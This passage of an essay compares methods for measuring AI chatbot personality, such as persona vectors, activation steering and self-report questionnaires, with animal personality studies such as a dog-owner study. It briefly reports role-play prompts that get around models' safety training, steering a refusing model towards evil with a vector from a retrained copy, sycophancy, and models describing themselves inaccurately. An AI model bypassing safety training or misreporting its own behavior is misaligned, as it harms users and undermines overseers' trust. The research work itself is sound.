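In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues described a way to find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied it to the Big Five. It works as follows:

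1. **Contrasting prompts:** Starting from a description of the trait, a language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes 40 questions that should bring out the trait and a scoring guide for an LLM judge.
2. **Replies:** The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The judge scores each reply from 0 to 100, and researchers usually keep only the replies that did what the prompt asked.
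3. **Difference of averages:** Researchers average the activations for each kind of reply and subtract one average from the other. The result is the persona vector.
4. **Projection:** For any new reply, they calculate how far its activations lie along the vector.
5. **Steering:** They add some multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes, and check whether its replies show more of the trait.

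Suppose a network has only two activations. Its sycophantic replies average (5, 2) and its frank ones average (2, −2), so the persona vector is the difference, (3, 4), with a length of 5. A new reply with activations (4, 1) has a projection of (4 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 3.2. The average projection is 4.6 for the sycophantic replies and −0.4 for the frank ones, so the new reply is closer to the sycophantic average. Steering by adding half the persona vector would move the new reply to (5.5, 3) and raise its projection to 5.7.

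Other groups have repeated the method on other models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor from OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from its training. Vectors from a snapshot 0.22 percent of the way through the first stage of training could still steer the finished chatbot. They found similar results in Apertus, another open model.

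Steering works better for some traits than others. Feng and colleagues raised a model's score for "outgoing" from 45 to 98 out of 100, but its score for "self-interested" only from 8 to 21. "Dependable" started at 94, so it had little room to rise. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried steering two models on 53 traits. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write evil replies, so there were no evil replies to average into a steering vector. But a vector from a retrained copy of the model could steer the original towards evil.

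### How closely projections match behavior

The projections match other measures very well when the test resembles how researchers built the vector. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), a language model wrote system prompts calling for a trait at five levels, and the vector scores rose roughly linearly with the level. Feng and colleagues found that steering strength usually correlated above .9 with judged scores on a Big Five questionnaire they had rewritten as scenarios.

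The match is weaker for other kinds of text. Geng and colleagues found a median correlation of .33 between fictional characters' dialogue and people's ratings. It rose only to .40 for the 195 traits on which the model's associations best matched people's. These figures aren't directly comparable with the .9, because Feng and colleagues compared a few strengths of steering, which they could make as different as they liked.

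*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a prediction. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and built a vector for each role. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the models' usual manner as a helpful assistant. The study defined the axis as the average activations in that usual manner minus the average across the roles, so a low projection onto it means the model has moved away from its usual character.

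They then ran two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played a role and answered a harmless question. In the second, the user made one of 440 harmful requests. Lower projections in the first turn went with higher rates of harmful replies in the second, with correlations between .39 and .52, depending on the model. The harm judge's verdicts matched a person's on 91.6 percent of 200 replies.

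This is better evidence than a test that repeats the trait words, because the researchers measured the projection before the harmful request and did not use harmfulness to define the axis. But the axis measures a role's distance from the assistant, not its wickedness. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. The correlations also compare roles, not models.

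A projection from a single reply measures something closer to a mood than a trait. Lu and colleagues predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in projections from the user's latest message alone. The models stayed close to their usual character in conversations about coding and drifted from it when users were distressed or asked about the model's own awareness. To measure a trait, researchers would have to average projections over many users and topics, as they do with counts of grooming.

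### The circularity of persona vectors

A chimpanzee's genes exist before anyone rates its personality, but researchers build a persona vector from a description of the trait. The description shapes the prompts and the scoring guide, and a judge uses that guide to choose the replies that go into the vector. Researchers then steer the model with the vector, and usually the same judge checks the result with the same guide.

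If the model and the judge both associate sycophancy with gushing, the vector will pick up gushing, steering will produce more of it, and the judge will rate the output as more sycophantic. Every step will then seem to work, even if the model is no more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Language models may well share such associations, since Geng and colleagues found that one model's associations closely matched people's.

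Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found this kind of gap when they steered a model towards forgiveness in games with money at stake. The judge rated the model's replies as more forgiving, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. When it had to decide how much to send to a player who had betrayed it, it wrote at length about rebuilding trust but sent smaller amounts, around $30. When they steered it towards altruism in a game about making amends, the ratings tripled but its offers rose by only half.

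Zeng and colleagues' results may reflect a halo effect. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked 7 of the 17 traits as desirable in a clinician. Both models showed six of these seven strongly without steering, but none of the ten undesirable traits were strong in both. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models' default behavior follows the norms of their training, but a judge that gives good replies high marks for every good quality would produce the same pattern. The judge was also one of the two models in the study, gpt-oss-20b. The researchers checked its ratings against another judge's on a third model, but only for three traits, all undesirable.

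To check the judge, Geng and colleagues had four people read the same 100 replies and decide which end of a trait scale each one showed. The people agreed with each other 76 percent of the time and with the judge 73 percent of the time, so the judge interprets a reply about as well as a person does. But the replies came from prompts that told the model to show the trait, so this result doesn't show that the vector measures anything in ordinary conversations.

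### Breaking the circle

Researchers could avoid this circularity by testing projections on ordinary conversations, with no trait words in the prompts, against a measure that doesn't use an LLM judge. People could rate how sycophantic the replies are, or a program could count how often the model abandons a correct answer. The raters should not see the description used to produce the vector, since they might then look for the same gushing.

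The simplest study would use one open model with many companies' system prompts, because all the projections would come from the same network. About 47 system prompts would be enough to detect a true correlation of .40, if the projections and the counts were both very reliable. This would test whether projections onto the vector distinguish one company's chatbot from another's, which is closer to what a keeper does than scoring characters that researchers invented.

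Comparing different models is harder because each network has its own activations, so a projection of 3.2 in one can't be compared with a projection of 3.2 in another. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a score based on positive, negative and neutral prompts for each trait. In the two-number example, the new reply is 72 percent of the way from frank to sycophantic, and percentages can be compared between models. But a model that barely acts sycophantic when prompted to would have a short scale, so a small change in its behavior would look large.

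### Changing the internal state

Steering has an advantage over nearly all of the animal evidence because it is an experiment. If chimpanzees with a certain gene are more conscientious, another gene inherited along with it may be responsible. When researchers add a vector to a model's activations without changing the prompt, only the vector can explain a consistent change in the replies.

Animal researchers can sometimes do something similar. According to Wilson and colleagues, vasopressin injections into the hypothalamus made hamsters scent-mark more, and a drug that blocks the vasopressin receptor reduced aggression in males. But zoos would not inject a chimpanzee's brain to test a personality rating, and a hamster's behavior may change from one day to the next for many reasons besides the injection. A model can answer the same question thousands of times, with and without the vector, and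 no answer affects the next.

Sun and Zhang's altruism vector changed what the model did as well as how it wrote. In a game where the model could give away any part of $100, it gave an average of $15 without steering and up to $55 with it. A program could check these amounts without a definition of "altruistic", although Sun and Zhang used a language model to extract them from the replies.

Steering away from altruism reduced gifts slightly at first, but stronger steering made them rise again. The opposite of a trait may therefore lie in a different direction, and one number may not be enough to describe how selfish or generous a model is. Very strong steering in either direction made the model less coherent, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Any change found at such strengths may come from damage to the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran a useful control for this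 by also steering with random directions.

Successful steering doesn't show that the vector causes a model's ordinary behavior. A drug can make a calm animal aggressive even if natural differences in aggression have another cause. Lu and colleagues tested the vector's role in ordinary behavior more directly by limiting how far the activations could move away from the assistant end of the axis. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts that used a role to get around the model's safety training, without hurting performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Movement along the axis must therefore have contributed to many of the harmful replies, whatever the axis should be called.

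## Two studies checked against all seven tests

Researchers rarely run more than two or three of the seven tests on the same subjects. Gosling, Kwan and John's 2003 study of dogs and Contreras's 2026 study of language models are among the more thorough, and they address similar questions. Gosling and his colleagues asked whether people can judge dogs as accurately as they judge other people, and Contreras asked whether models' answers about themselves match how they behave.

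### The two designs

The University of Texas at Austin's press release *unique animal personalities identifiable to observers* (2003) describes a study of 78 dogs and their owners, recruited at a dog park. Each owner rated the dog on energy, affection, emotional reactivity and intelligence, and rated their own personality. A friend who knew them both then rated the dog and the owner. Three strangers rated how each dog behaved during a session in the park, and another group rated the dogs from photographs alone.

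Earlier studies had given models questionnaires written for people, so a mismatch between their answers and their behavior could have arisen just because human trait words don't fit chatbots. To rule out that explanation, Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested detail. Of these, 240 were statements for the model to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 were short scenarios with four possible responses. The statements described habits ("I tend to") and avoided feelings ("I feel"). Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

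To see how the models behaved, Contreras gave each one 20 ordinary requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 responses. One user planned to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asked for thoughts, and another asked how many litter boxes two cats need. LLM judges rated all the responses, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The raters scored statements such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked."

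The table separates the models' self-reports from the observers' ratings, because they did very differently on the tests.

| Test | Dogs, rated by owners | Models, rated by themselves | Models, rated by observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | .62 with a friend | .09 with people | .51 between people and LLM judges |
| Origin of the trait structure | Not tested | Not tested against behavior | Not tested |
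| Stability | Not tested | Repeated runs only | Not tested |
| Match with behavior | .27 with strangers' ratings in the park | .12 between verbosity and word count | .44 between people's verbosity ratings and word count |
| Distinctness of traits | Not one of the study's criteria | Compared only with another questionnaire | Not tested, but the published scores suggest a problem |
| Prediction of later outcomes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
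| Biological or internal correlates | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

### Consistent scales

The dog scales had a Cronbach's alpha of about .83. The models' questionnaire scales had higher alphas, .93 or above, but turned out to be much less accurate than the dog scales.

The high alphas are partly due to how Contreras chose the items. For the final questionnaire, Contreras kept only the 100 of 240 statements that grouped cleanly with others in the first 15 runs. Contreras checked this by recalculating alpha from the other 15 runs and got almost the same values. But those runs came from the same 25 models, which gave nearly the same answers each time, so the check provides little evidence of how the scales would perform with new models.

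A correctly calculated alpha does not guarantee correct scores, as an error in an earlier version of the paper shows. Contreras calculated alpha correctly but forgot to reverse some of the items when adding up the scores used in the comparison with behavior. The resulting guardedness scores correlated at −.42 with the correct ones, so models that described themselves as cautious tended to get low scores. The earlier version reported a positive correlation between self-reported guardedness and people's ratings, which disappeared when Contreras fixed the mistake.

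### Agreement

Owners' and friends' ratings correlated at .62 for the dogs and .55 for the owners. With 78 subjects, the 95 percent confidence interval around a single correlation of .62 runs from .46 to .74, and around .55 from .37 to .69. The study therefore supports the claim that people judge dogs about as well as they judge people, but not that they judge dogs better. Some of the agreement may come from conversation, since a friend has probably heard the owner's stories about the dog.

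People and LLM judges agreed about the models at .51 on average (.28 to .66). The figure for dogs is close, at .62, but it is the agreement between one owner and one friend. The .51 is the agreement between two averages, one of about 37 human ratings per model and the other of two or three judges' ratings of 100 responses. Averages should agree much better than single ratings if both groups see the same traits.

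Agreement about single responses was low. Two or more people read each response, and the intraclass correlations for their averaged ratings ranged from .18 for responsiveness to .43 for guardedness. The LLM judges agreed closely on guardedness (.82) but not on deference (.31). Contreras had set a minimum correlation of .65 between judges beforehand, and they fell short of it on three of the five traits. Deference may be the hardest trait to rate because it is unclear how much a chatbot should defer. If a user has already decided to drop out of college, one rater may see supporting the decision as deferential, and another may see it as polite.

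### Match with behavior

Owners' ratings of their dogs correlated at .27 with the strangers' ratings of behavior in the park, compared with .22 for ratings of people. Both correlations are small, about the size of Mischel's "personality coefficient". But a single session in a park is a small sample of a dog's behavior, which lowers the correlation.

The owner and the strangers could also have agreed because they shared stereotypes based on the dog's appearance. Judges who saw only photographs of the dogs provided a way to test this. They agreed with one another at .76, so such stereotypes exist.

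The researchers then removed these impressions from the comparison, and the match between owners and strangers fell only from .27 to .26, so appearance explains very little of it. In a partial correlation, a drop of that size would occur if the impressions from photographs correlated at .20 with the owners' ratings and at .10 with the strangers'. If they correlated at .50 with both, the match would fall to .03.

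But photographs don't show everything that could mislead both the owners and the strangers. A nervous owner may describe the dog as nervous and also hold it back in front of the strangers, who would then see a nervous dog. The test is also slightly weaker because the strangers rated the behavior instead of counting acts.

Contreras did use a program to count some behavior. Models that people rated as more verbose wrote more words (.44) and used more disclaimers (.41). The program counted all 100 responses from each model, while people read between 7 and 19 of them, so the raters hadn't seen most of the behavior. However, the prompts were the same, and the confidence intervals are wide (.08 to .73 for words, and .01 to .63 for disclaimers).

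The self-reports did worse. Self-reported verbosity, which barely predicted word count, was only weakly related to disclaimers (.26). Models that described themselves as verbose offered further help more often (.35), but the confidence interval barely excludes zero.

Guardedness has no useful check of this kind. Contreras counted phrases such as "I can't" and advice to consult a professional, but models that people rated as more guarded used fewer of them (−.42). The prompts mostly invited caution rather than outright refusal, and the count seems to have picked up polite deflections. Contreras rightly dropped the measure, since either the count or the ratings could be wrong.

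### Whether raters could tell the traits apart

Contreras published every model's average human rating on each trait, which allows a test of distinctness that the paper does not report. Across the 25 models, people's ratings of guardedness and responsiveness correlate at about −.75. The reliabilities of these ratings are .62 and .47, so if the errors on the two traits were independent, even a perfect negative relationship between the traits would produce a correlation of only about −.54.

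The errors must therefore overlap. The same people scored the same few responses on both traits, so one evasive response among a model's dozen would lower its responsiveness score and raise its guardedness score. A halo effect could also have linked the two ratings. Either way, the human ratings of guardedness probably reflect general unhelpfulness as well as caution.

The most striking failure of the self-reports is hard to interpret because the questionnaire and the raters measured different things. Self-reported guardedness correlated at −.14 with people's ratings, but this is weak evidence that models can't describe their own caution. The questionnaire asked about things like refusing requests that someone could misuse, while the raters judged whether the model had held back, even in answers about crocodiles and alligators. When Contreras used only the four prompts written to invite caution,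 such as a request for a thriller scene about getting a fake driver's license, the correlation was .35 (−.05 to .62). Each model had only about seven human ratings on those prompts, so the result justifies a better test but doesn't show that the questionnaire works.

The questionnaire also has a problem with distinctness. Self-reported guardedness correlated at .46 with the number of words a model wrote, while self-reported verbosity correlated at only .12. One or two of the 30 such correlations in the table would be significant by chance, but a verbosity scale should still predict length better than a guardedness scale does.

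For dogs, Jones and Gosling (2005) reviewed temperament tests, found that early results on distinctness were mixed and asked for more studies.

### Judging oneself and judging someone else

In the dog study, someone who knew the dog had to rate it, while in Contreras's study the model rated itself. The dog owners also rated their own personalities, and their ratings agreed with their friends' at .55, so self-description can match what others see, at least in people. The equivalent figure for the models was .09, with a confidence interval from −.07 to .18.

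The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a friend has known the owner for some time, while Contreras's raters saw only a few responses from each model and gave unreliable ratings. But that unreliability does not explain the gap, because the correlations for four of the five traits were still between −.18 and .26 after Contreras corrected for it.

Contreras suggests that companies' training teaches models to describe themselves as good assistants without making their behavior match. The scores are consistent with this. Every model rated itself below 2 out of 5 on deference. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

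Verbosity seems to be the exception, with a correlation of .40 between self-reports and people's ratings, or .71 after correction. But this result depends heavily on one model. GPT-5.4 Nano's self-reported verbosity was 3.7 standard deviations below the average, far lower than any other model's, and people also rated it the least verbose. The published scores for each model, which are rounded, give a correlation of .35, but this falls to about .11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. Contreras's own check was more favorable, with the correlation never falling below .20 when any one developer was left out. Still, the result may mean only that one unusually brief model described itself accurately.

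On responsiveness, the self-reports matched the LLM judges' ratings (.53) better than people's (.18), perhaps because models and judges share an idea of what a good assistant says. A shared preference for long, well-formatted or enthusiastic answers doesn't seem to explain the match, because the link with the judges became slightly stronger (.67) when Contreras adjusted for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Similarly, in the dog study, the photograph judges' shared ideas about dogs produced agreement.

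The observers' ratings of the models are more like the owners' ratings of dogs than the models' self-reports are. In both cases, people watched the subject act, agreed somewhat with another set of observers, and gave ratings that were somewhat related to its behavior.

### How uncertain 25 models leave the results

Most single correlations in Contreras's study have confidence intervals that extend .35 to .45 on either side. For human–judge agreement on responsiveness, the estimate is .59 and the interval runs from .06 to .86.

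The average of .09 across the five traits is more precise than the result for any one trait, so the study is good evidence that the questionnaire does not work well in general but much weaker evidence about any single trait. For example, the difference between .53 and .18 on responsiveness has a p-value of .042, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five traits.

The dog study had about three times as many subjects, but its sample was also fairly small for detecting correlations of the size it found. A study of 78 dogs has about a two in three chance of detecting a single true correlation of .27, and it would need about 105 dogs to have an 80 percent chance.

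### The tests that neither study ran

Neither study tested stability over time. Contreras compared the first 15 runs of each model with the last 15 and found correlations of .965 or higher, but all the runs came from the same model versions within about a week. Gosling, Kwan and John collected their ratings only once.

Neither study compared the structure of the ratings with the structure of behavior. The dog study took its four traits from earlier research, so it could show that owners rated dogs accurately on those traits, but not that differences between dogs actually fall into those four groups. Later work on projection by Kwan and colleagues makes it less likely that the owners were describing themselves. Contreras's factors came from the questionnaire answers alone, and the observers rated only one statement per trait, so their ratings could not show whether behavior groups the same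 way.

Neither study followed its subjects to a later outcome. Contreras calls the comparison with behavior "predictive validity," but the questionnaires and the behavioral prompts were given during the same two weeks of March 2026. Neither study collected biological or internal measurements.

### A dog study for chatbots

A study that matched the dog design would need people who know a particular chatbot well. Its subjects could be chatbots that companies have set up for their customers or staff, each consisting of a model version and a system prompt. There are many more of these than model developers, so finding 105 would be realistic. But many would run on the same few models, and the analysis would have to account for that.

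Someone who has used the chatbot for months would take the owner's place and rate it on traits such as guardedness and verbosity. A second regular user, who has had different conversations with it and has never discussed it with the first, would take the friend's place. Like the dog owners, both would also rate themselves and have a friend rate them, to provide a human benchmark. The researchers would need to confirm that the company had not changed the model or its instructions during those months.

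In place of the park session, the researchers would give every chatbot the same requests. Three strangers who don't know the chatbot's name would rate its responses, and a program would count whatever it could. This improves on the dog park because the regular user wouldn't be there to influence the chatbot's behavior. Each trait should have its own raters, as in Romer and Revelle's ideal procedure.

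Another group of people would rate the chatbot's personality from only its name, logo and opening greeting, instead of from photographs. Suppose the regular users' ratings correlate at .27 with the strangers' ratings. If the correlation is still .26 after controlling for these first impressions, as it was for the dogs, the users probably learned something from their conversations. If it falls to .05, either the users were mostly rating the brand, or people could tell most of how the chatbot behaves from its greeting. Giving some users the same chatbot under a different name would help separate these explanations.

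Each chatbot would also answer Contreras's questionnaire. The researchers could then compare its self-description with ratings by people who know it well, just as the dog study compared owners' self-descriptions with their friends' ratings of them. If the correlation were still close to .09, the raters' lack of familiarity with the chatbot could not explain it.
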